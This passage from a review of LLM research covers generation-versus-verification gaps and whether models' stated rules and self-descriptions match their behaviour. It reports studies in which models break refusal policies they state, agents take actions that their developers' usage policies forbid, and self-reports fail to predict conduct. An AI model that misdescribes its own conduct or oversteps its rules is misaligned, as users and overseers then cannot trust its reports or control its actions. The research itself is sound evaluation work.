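The false statements may have made verification too easy, though. In the published examples, they pair the invented drug with a real disease, such as malaria. A model could reject that pairing using what it had already learned about malaria, and accept the true statement because it had seen both invented names before. It could do both without having learned which drug cures which invented disease. Pairing Hoibalbali with another of the invented diseases would be a harder test.

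### After an update

Next, the researchers replaced the drug named as the cure in every training sentence and continued training. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new drug and almost never the old one. But when asked to validate an answer, they accepted either drug. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences didn't include an explicit correction of the old answer, and real news often doesn't either.

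In this case generating is more reliable than judging. If a model always names the new drug but accepts either drug when judging, its generated answers are all correct, while its judgments are correct only half the time on an even mix of old and new answers. Familiarity would also explain this result, since the model has seen both drugs paired with the disease.

Commercial models show a weaker version of the same problem. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position in a nearby week than one picked at random from the top ten. After adjusting for the year and the number of weeks between the song's week and the week in question, the odds of a correct rejection were roughly 40% lower for both models. They were most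 often confused by songs from the week before or after.

### Commercial models of different sizes

The study also tested six commercial models on the closing value of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and a lottery's winning numbers, for dates from 2002 to 2024. The table averages the results across the three subjects. The last column applies the usual correction for chance, which *The Future of Facts* does not report.

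| Model | Right answers generated | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Verdicts that were right | Verdicts, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 0.64 |
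| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 0.34 |

Before correction, verification scores are 18 to 39 points higher than generation scores, and the gap is larger for smaller models. The paper concludes that distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) widens the gap. But for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, the corrected verification score is within four points of the generation score.

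We would see this pattern if each model could answer some of the questions and guessed its verdicts on the rest. For example, a model that could answer 30% of the questions would get 65% of its verdicts right, and GPT-5.4 mini got 63%. The fewer questions a model can answer, the more guessing adds to its verdict score, so the raw gap grows as models shrink even if they are no better at judging than at answering. GPT-5.4 nano is a special case because it declined to answer many of the open questions but never declined to give a verdict.

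Models judge moderately well-known facts more reliably than they generate them, though the averages hide this. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of altered ones, for an overall accuracy of 84%, or 0.68 after correcting for chance. The researchers describe three stages: models can neither generate nor verify the most obscure facts, can only verify somewhat better-known ones, and can do both for well-known ones. For lottery numbers, the models did not fully reach the third stage in any year.

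In this middle range, showing the model the possible answers can help. Suppose two people disagree about the score of a 2013 game and one of them is right. If GPT-5.4 judges the two claims separately, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. When asked for the score, it answers correctly half the time.

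Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed generation. It mainly made the GPT models more likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong. GPT-5.4 mini's acceptance of right answers rose from 71% to 91%, but its rejection of wrong ones fell from 54% to 43%.

### Facts that models hold but don't recall

Reasoning helps much more when the comparison is with no reasoning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally preceded it, and as *known* if the model could answer questions about it without that passage. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. With reasoning, they failed to recall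 11–12%.

The definitions exaggerate this difference. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of another set. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%.

Comparing question formats provides better evidence. If the original text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question is where they played it, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig there. When asked directly, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 74% in reverse. When the models could choose from a list of options, the reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because they help equally in both directions. However, the wrong options may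 have been easier to rule out in the reverse questions. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's recall gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that models hold but practically never produce. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model gave 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the right answer if it had not come up. They then scored every answer in several ways, including:

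- the probability that the model generates it
- the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether it is correct
- the output of a *probe*, a small classifier that the researchers trained to predict correctness from the model's internal signals

They measured knowledge as the share of answer pairs, one right and one wrong, in which the right answer scored higher. Scoring an answer by asking the model whether it was true worked better than scoring it by the probability of generating it, for every model and every kind of question. The probe beat the best of the other methods by an average of 40%.

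One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows four of Gemma-2-9B's answers.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
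| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |

The "True" column ranks the answers better than the generation column does, but if a user asked for a yes/no verdict, the model would call all four correct.

For about 9% of questions, a probe trained to read the model's internal signals ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The signals therefore contain information that the model's answers don't reveal. This doesn't show that the model itself could use that information to judge answers, because the researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions with known answers.

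The probe also missed many right answers that the models produced. At least one sampled answer was right for 44.3% of questions, but the probe picked a right answer for only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the models' ordinary single answers. When the researchers added the missing right answers to the lists of sampled answers, the probe picked a right answer for 32.0% of questions.

### Judging and producing appropriate language

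Someone who asks "How old is the current king of France?" wrongly assumes that France has a king, and a good reply corrects the assumption. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) examined whether models that can judge such replies can also produce them. They tested 14 models on three kinds of task and concluded that many are much better at judging than at generating.

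Questions containing false assumptions provide only weak evidence that judging is more reliable than generating. Three models labelled replies to politically sensitive questions in German as accepting the false assumption, rejecting it or unclear. On one set, Mistral-7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its own replies but labelled 33% of replies correctly. With three labels, random choice would also get about 33%. The judging prompt also included the false assumption, which the model had to detect without help when replying.

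The other two tasks used single words. In one, also in German, the model chose between two words, such as "the" or "a" before "sun", or judged a sentence that already contained one of them. In the other, in English, it filled in a colour so that a conclusion followed from a set of statements, or judged whether a finished conclusion followed.

| Model | Word choice: judging | Word choice: producing | Logic: judging | Logic: producing |
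|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 45% | 51% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% | 47% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% | 41% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table leaves out Claude's logic results because very few of its verdicts were in the required format.

Word choice is the fairest comparison because choosing and judging both have two options, so a guess is equally likely to be right. Ten of the 14 models judged sentences more accurately than they chose words. Many tended to write "a" where the context called for "the", perhaps because the prompt had already used "a", but recognised the mistake in a finished sentence. The two strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always chose the right word but misjudged 14% and 18% of the sentences, respectively.

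On the logic task, no model except GPT-5 got more than 56% of its verdicts right, and random guessing would get about half right. Guessing is much less likely to produce a suitable colour, so Llama's 48-point advantage in judging over generating is no evidence that it could judge.

### What a model gains by filtering its own answers

Another way to measure judging is by how much it improves a model's answers. An early example is *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which compared a model's average answer with the one judged best out of several. Either a second model picked that answer, or the researchers picked it based on how severe a model's criticisms of the answers were. On simple tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting, choosing by criticisms worked better, but only after a person had checked that the criticisms were valid.

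Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the gain from filtering. In the simplest case,

gap = accuracy of the answers the validator keeps − accuracy of all the answers

The *relative gap* divides this gain by the room for improvement, so a rise from 90% to 95% gives 0.5. Song and colleagues calculate it for each question and average the results.

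The gap can be positive even when a model judges less accurately than it generates. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and its validator keeps 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. It then keeps right answers equal to 56% of the total and wrong answers equal to 10%, so about 85% of the kept answers are right. Accuracy rises from 80% to about 85%, a gap of about 5 points, although only 66% of the validator's verdicts are right.

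The researchers sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been tuned for conversation. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from most methods of judging. With some methods, such as having the model explain its judgement before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in training, but the absolute gap did not. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge increased the gain and a stronger generator reduced it, presumably because a good generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

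The gain also depended on the task, as these results for three Qwen-2 models show.

| Parameters | Factual questions: accuracy | Gain from filtering | 4 × 4 sudoku: accuracy | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

For the factual questions, the table gives the better of two filtering settings. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can answer a factual question only if it has learned the fact, and that judging adds little. *The Future of Facts* replies that these may be well-known facts, for which generation has already caught up with verification. This is hard to reconcile with the largest model getting fewer than half of the questions right, although strict marking may have lowered its score.

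The source of the wrong answers probably matters too. Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own mistakes, which are the wrong answers they find most plausible. In the basketball and share-price tests, the researchers made wrong answers by randomly altering the right ones. A validator may be good at rejecting random alterations and still approve its own errors.

Even on mathematics, the gains were modest. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from any single method of judging, and 3.7 from keeping only the answers that passed all three. These figures are slightly inflated because they rely on the cut-off scores that worked best. Two or three rounds of filtering and retraining reduced the gap almost to zero. The models' answers also became less varied, so a large batch of attempts was less likely to include a correct one.

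The results are therefore closer than they seem to those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at generating them. In both studies, judging improved the models' maths answers only a little. A gain this small can be measured with many samples, but a user who asks a model to choose among a few answers would hardly notice it.

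### Which answers are easy to check

Judging has the clearest advantage when a short, definite test separates right answers from wrong ones. A finished 4 × 4 sudoku must have the numbers 1 to 4 once in each row, column and 2 × 2 box. Judging a solution therefore takes 12 simple checks and a comparison with the numbers printed in the puzzle, while solving the puzzle may require trying a number, running into a contradiction and going back. A model still has to carry out the checks correctly, which probably explains why only the largest models benefited.

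Facts have no such test. To check that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, a model needs the same knowledge it would need to name the band. Seeing the name may help it recall a stored fact that it couldn't produce unprompted. If it never learned the fact, it can only guess or judge by whether the answer sounds familiar.

Long texts can be harder to check than to write. A story of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs of sentences, any of which could be contradictory. A model can write a fluent story without comparing them all, but a validator that misses the one contradictory pair gives the wrong verdict. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, by Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, almost all the models did little better than chance at checking stories of up to 4,000 words.

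## What models say about their own conduct, and what they do

A statement such as "I never recommend a specific dose of a medicine" also proposes a property, in this case of the model's own replies. The model can't look up those replies, so it has to predict them. Researchers who compare such statements with conduct find that models often break the rules they state. In some tests, a model's description of itself predicts its behaviour no better than another model's does.

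### Refusal policies that models state

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policies on 45 categories of potentially harmful request, such as copyright infringement and risky financial advice. Each model answered five questions: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether phrasing matters, and how it would sum up its policy in one sentence. DeepSeek-V3.1 then sorted the policies into four types:

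- *absolute*: the model always refuses
- *conditional*: the model refuses unless certain conditions hold
- *adaptive*: the answer also depends on how the user frames the request
- *opaque*: the policy is too vague to test

The models then received 11,874 requests each, or 47,496 in all, in new conversations that did not include the policies. A program determined whether each policy implied a refusal and compared that prediction with the model's reply. The consistency score is the share of testable requests on which the prediction matched the reply, averaged over categories.

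| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Consistency score | Refused original harmful requests | Refused reworded ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

The reasoning model, o4-mini, had the highest score but gave no testable policy for 29% of the categories. When asked about hate speech, for example, it replied only that it couldn't share that. If those categories count as failures, its score drops to 0.568, barely above GPT-4.1's. The four models stated the same type of policy for only five of the 45 categories.

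A mismatch doesn't always mean that the model behaved badly. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, then wrote a friendly Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Most people would see nothing wrong with the post, so the mistake was in the stated policy. The questions presented every category as a matter of safety and asked for precise rules, which Mittal acknowledges could have made the models' commitments more absolute.

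### What the consistency score measures

The score depends much less on a policy's content than the score's name suggests. The harmful requests include no context that would justify an exception, so absolute, conditional and adaptive policies all predict a refusal. The audit also included harmless requests, but all 14,072 mismatches came from the harmful ones. A model that refused every harmful request would therefore score close to 1, whatever policies it had stated.

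The audit used 450 original harmful requests and 9,000 rewordings of them (10 originals and 200 rewordings per category), so the score for an absolute policy is mostly the share of rewordings that the model refused.

The audit appears to have left the rewordings out when it tested adaptive policies, which would have made the test easier. GPT-4.1 had about 113 mismatches under its 32 adaptive policies. Its score of 0.636 on those policies would mean about 116 mismatches if only the 320 original requests counted, but more than 2,400 if the rewordings counted too. The easier test would explain much of GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek and Llama. On absolute policies alone, GPT-4.1 scored 0.324, compared with 0.264 for DeepSeek, 0.214 for Llama and 0.777 for o4-mini.

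The refusal rates on the original requests make a fairer comparison. Every testable policy predicted a refusal, so a model contradicted its policy whenever it did not refuse. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek did this on about a third of these requests, and Llama on 44%. The mismatch is still large, but much smaller than the overall scores imply.

Mistakes in labelling the replies could change these figures. A program labelled most replies by searching for 48 phrases such as "I cannot". If a model declined without using any of these phrases and offered safety advice, the program could count the reply as compliance. The cloud service that hosted the models also blocked some requests, and the audit counted those blocks as refusals by the model.

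DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the replies that the program marked as unclear. It is also one of the four models under evaluation, so it classified its own policies and some of its own replies. Mittal incorrectly describes it as external to the four. This overlap probably had little effect on the scores. GPT-4o's classifications of DeepSeek's policies matched DeepSeek's own in 43 of 45 cases, and treating partial refusals more or less strictly changed the scores by at most 0.008. The two judges disagreed more about o4-mini's policies, and GPT-4o classified 13 more of them as opaque than DeepSeek did.

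### Rules that developers publish

Developers also publish rules for their models. A model may have to produce replies that fit these rules and judge whether they do, even though it did not propose the rules itself. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines *three-way consistency* as agreement among the published rules, a model's replies and the same model's verdicts.

The researchers split each developer's document into separate statements, such as an instruction to be "rationally optimistic". GPT-4.1 then wrote test prompts for each statement, such as a message from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. The model under test replied, and in a separate request it judged whether its reply followed the statement. The score is the share of replies that the model judged to have followed the statement.

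| Developer | Document | Statements | Prompts | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution, 2023 version | 49 | 980 | 0.816 |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, April 2025 version | 46 | 920 | 0.759 |
| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022 | 23 | 460 | 0.64 |

A model that approved all its own replies would score 1, so this measure has the same weakness as a simple count of self-approvals. That weakness doesn't seem to have affected these results much, because the scores were similar when the researchers averaged the verdicts of three models from different developers.

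The scores are still a poor way to rank the developers, because each faced different rules and prompts. Google's models also had to follow rules written for an older system. The researchers chose prompts that would produce both good and bad replies, so the scores don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use.

Some of the failures came from the wording of the rules. One statement in OpenAI's document required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the statement's narrow wording and missed its purpose.

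OpenAI's own evaluation, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026), used 596 prompts covering every section of the Model Spec that applies to text. In one prompt, the developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and the user then asks for three, so the right response is one haiku. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply using a short rubric that a person had checked.

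| Model | Replies that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The model with the highest score was also the grader, so its grades may be biased towards its own replies. Its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could also be chance with this number of prompts. The improvement since GPT-4o is much larger, but part of it may have come from OpenAI changing the Model Spec after it trained the older models. The prompts are simple, everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

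Agents can do much worse in scenarios that involve prohibited actions. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) tested 16 models in scenarios where some actions would break their own developer's usage policy. All 16 took such actions, at rates ranging from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nine did so in most runs.

Perfect adherence to a specification may also be impossible to define. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one principle in a specification against another, and found thousands of cases in which the specification contradicted itself or allowed more than one reading.

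None of these evaluations prompts a model to describe its own conduct. A model might state its developer's rules accurately because it learned them in training, yet have no information about how often it follows them.

### Descriptions of ordinary behaviour

Models also describe their everyday habits poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits typical of chatbots, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. Each model answered all 300 items 30 times. People then rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary prompts, without relying on the questionnaire.

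The models' self-descriptions were stable but mostly uninformative. Across five groups of habits, their correlation with human ratings averaged 0.09. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low average, since it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. For caution, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

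The best result was 0.40, for verbosity, which covers habits such as long introductions and unrequested offers of help. Even for this trait, the models' descriptions barely predicted how many words they wrote (0.12).

A questionnaire like this may underestimate the models' self-knowledge, because rating "I tend to be cautious" on a five-point scale also requires information about how cautious others are. Two models with equally accurate information about their own habits could use the scale differently.

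A question with definite options avoids that problem. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and classified their behaviour in 23 ways. One classification was whether an agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, at both points or never. The models' descriptions of what they typically do matched their most common behaviour on about half of the 23. Random guessing among four options would match a quarter of the time, so the descriptions contain some information, but too little to replace observation.

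What a model says about its own behaviour may not be specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models' answers about themselves predict their behaviour. A model's own answers predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, while other models' answers about *themselves* predicted that same behaviour with a score of 0.35. Answers about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. The study concludes that models have a theory of how AI behaves, but not of themselves in particular.

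A model that describes a typical assistant when asked about itself can be partly right without any self-knowledge. Most assistants refuse to help with serious violence, for example, so the model will usually be right about that. It will be less reliable where assistants differ, which is also where users have the most reason to ask.

### Whether models have privileged access

A model has *privileged access* if it has information about its own dispositions that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for this mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers ask models to report and whether the models have been trained to report it.

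The best-known evidence in favour is *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, such as the answer's second letter. If the model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". They then ran the prompt separately to check. The model had to predict without step-by-step reasoning, so it could not write out the answer first.

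They trained Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o to make such predictions about themselves, and trained each to make them about the other. If a model's knowledge came only from the training data, it should predict itself no better than the other model predicts it. The table shows how often each was right on kinds of task it was not trained on.

| Model making the prediction | About Llama-3.1-70B | About GPT-4o |
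|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the difference can't come from one being more capable. More data did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an already trained GPT-4o further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. This suggests that it was not just repeating memorised facts about its old behaviour.

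Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would write and then reading off the property. This would also explain why models could not predict the length of a long response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. All three depend on text too long to work out internally in one step.

Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", a behavior more closely related to honesty. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5% of the time.

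If self-simulation is the explanation, a model should be better at predicting its reply to one short request than at summarising its conduct over a whole category. The refusal policies in Mittal's audit are summaries of this kind. To state one accurately, a model relying on self-simulation would have to simulate its replies to many different requests at once.

### Evidence against privileged access

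Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that when two very different models are compared, one may predict itself better than the other does simply because it resembles itself more. They therefore tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

For pairs of sentences that differed by a word or so, they measured which sentence a model preferred in two ways:

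direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

stated preference = log P(model answers "sentence 1") − log P(model answers "sentence 2")

The researchers measured a model's direct preference from the probability it assigns to each sentence, and its stated preference from its reply to a question such as which sentence is better English. They averaged the stated preference over both orders of the sentences to cancel any bias towards one position. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

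A model's statements fit its own preferences no better than they fit those of a near-identical model, which is evidence against privileged access. On the grammar test, the correlations between statements and preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, and similarity between models explained the differences in correlation. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, also found no advantage for a model's statements about itself, including on random sequences of words with no right answer.

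The comparison with near-identical models is demanding, because a near-copy could simulate a model almost as well as the model simulates itself. But that doesn't explain the low correlations within each model, which show that a model's statements matched its own preferences poorly.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at self-prediction before training. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always giving the most common answer. Song, Mahowald and Hu gave their models no training in self-prediction. So models may have little ability to predict simple facts about their own replies by default, but be able to learn it.

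The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports a similar result from another test. Models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at predicting other models'.

### Describing a habit learned in training

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested a different kind of self-knowledge by training models to behave in a certain way, such as writing insecure code, without describing that behaviour in the training data. The models could then describe it, for example by stating that the code they write is insecure. Sherburn and colleagues found the reverse, that a model trained to sort strings could not state the rule.

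Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. After ordinary training, the models' answers showed awareness of the learned behaviour 100% of the time for risky economic choices and 82% of the time for insecure code. In a game where the model had to get someone to say a secret word, the figures were 72% for one word and 68% for another.

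Adding a single fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal signals had nearly the same effect as the training, so the model's answers about itself may have a simple explanation. One test question is whether the model prefers risk or safety. If training has pushed the model towards everything risky, it might answer "risk" because that is the risky option, without using any knowledge of its past behaviour.

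Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest another explanation: the original training data already links insecure code with descriptions of it. Training models on random preferences is a way to rule this out. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights and found that they could report those weights accurately. Further training in explaining their choices made the reports more accurate, including for other kinds of decision.

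Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined when this ability appears. Their models chose on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with hidden preferences about five features of a product. The value of a product to a character is

value = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₅z₅

where each z is a feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and each p is the weight the character gives it. Suppose that someone choosing a washing machine gives noise a weight of −0.8 and price a weight of −0.3, and ignores everything else. A quiet, expensive machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.9 has a value of −0.43. A louder, cheaper one with noise 0.7 and price 0.3 has a value of −0.65, so the right choice is the quiet one. The model saw only such choices in training, never the weights.

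The researchers used a model's choices to estimate the weights it was applying, then asked it in separate runs to state those weights. The table shows one 32-billion-parameter model at two stages of training.

| Training steps | Correlation of the weights it used with the true ones | Correlation of the weights it used with those it reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

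The model chose well before it could accurately report the weights it used, and it learned to report them without being trained to. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their weights accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reported weights correlated negatively with the weights used. A model's good choices therefore don't show that it can describe how it makes them.

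The later version also seems to have used some of the same internal components for choosing and reporting. In 32 matched pairs of models, the similarity between the components that mattered for the two tasks averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than accuracy alone, because a report could be right by coincidence. However, the questions were about invented characters with a few numerical preferences, which are far simpler than a policy on medical advice.

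### Access to internal signals

Some researchers ask models about their internal activity instead of their behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of result suggesting that models can report this activity. In one, researchers label texts using a model's internal signals, and the model learns from these examples to predict the label of a new text. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do this equally well from the words alone. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the texts, the models did little better than always giving the most common label.

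In another experiment, researchers add a pattern that represents a concept to a model's internal signals, then ask the model whether anything has tampered with those signals. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the text pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported tampering in this condition too, even when their instructions explained the difference. The models seem to have detected something unusual, but not whether it came from the text or from a change to their internal signals.

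Models can sometimes locate a change made to their own processing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one it was. In the best setting, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier reading the model's internal signals was right 99.1% of the time, and it did better than chance even on an untrained network. The change is easy to detect from those signals, so a model's success at locating it doesn't show that the model could also report why it refused a request.

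There is some evidence that a model's internal signals contain information about its factual knowledge that another model's signals lack. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal signals or those of a different model. The results were similar overall, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where the two models differed, the model's own signals were about 5% more useful for factual questions but no more useful for mathematics. The models did not have to report anything, so they may not be able to use these signals when they describe themselves.

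### What a user can infer

Suppose a user asks a deployed assistant whether it recommends doses of medicine, and it replies that it never does. The reply is some evidence about its conduct, because assistants often share the same rules and the model may have learned what its developer wants. But it is weak evidence that this assistant is stricter than another. In Mittal's audit, the two models that most often claimed to refuse without exception also refused the reworded requests least often.

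Claims that use the word "never" need particular caution because a single exception makes them false. A model that declines to describe its rules may still follow strict ones. For example, o4-mini refused the original harmful requests 94% of the time, although it gave no testable policy for many of the categories.

The statement may also influence the model more in the conversation where the model makes it, as the sorting rules did for GPT-4 in Loo and colleagues' study. An assistant that has just promised not to recommend doses may keep to that for the rest of the conversation, then recommend one to another user. None of these studies tested this for refusal policies, but checking the statement in the same conversation could make it look more reliable than it is.

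A better check is to submit actual requests in new conversations. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a simple version, in which researchers ask a model whether it would refuse a particular request, then submit that request in a new conversation and compare the prediction with the response. Predicting the response to one request is also closer to the kind of self-prediction that models can learn.

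An assistant that declines all of 20 varied requests for a dose could still recommend a dose in up to about 14% of similar conversations, because a model with that failure rate would pass 20 independent tests about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it declines all of 300 requests, the limit falls to about 1%.

Few users can run hundreds of tests, but developers can. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their published specifications. For a user who needs to rely on a rule, a measured adherence rate is more useful than the model's own assurance that it follows the rule.

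## Why the two abilities come apart

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why a model can produce an answer or state a rule and then misjudge or misapply it. The model may work out the answer in a part of the network that it doesn't use when judging the answer. The question that asks for the judgement may itself be hard to process. Training may reward fluent writing more than accurate checking. The design of the network may separate descriptions of a procedure from the ability to carry it out. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they have different implications for whether larger models and written reasoning should help.

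### A sum that comes too late

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal computations of four small models as the models checked simple addition. Each model read a problem, such as how many apples Jane has if she starts with 5 and buys 8 more, followed by a worked solution. The prompt ended with "The above reasoning is", and the researchers recorded whether the most likely next word was one like "valid" or one like "invalid".

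The solution states the total twice, so there were three ways to make it wrong:

- in the equation only: "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples."
- in the final answer only: "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."
- in both places: "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

A model scored a point only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct version, so random guessing would score about 25% and always answering "valid" would score zero.

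| Model | Error in the equation | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models gave the right total every time they had to complete the equation themselves. They could work out that 5 + 8 is 13, but they usually approved 16 if the solution repeated it.

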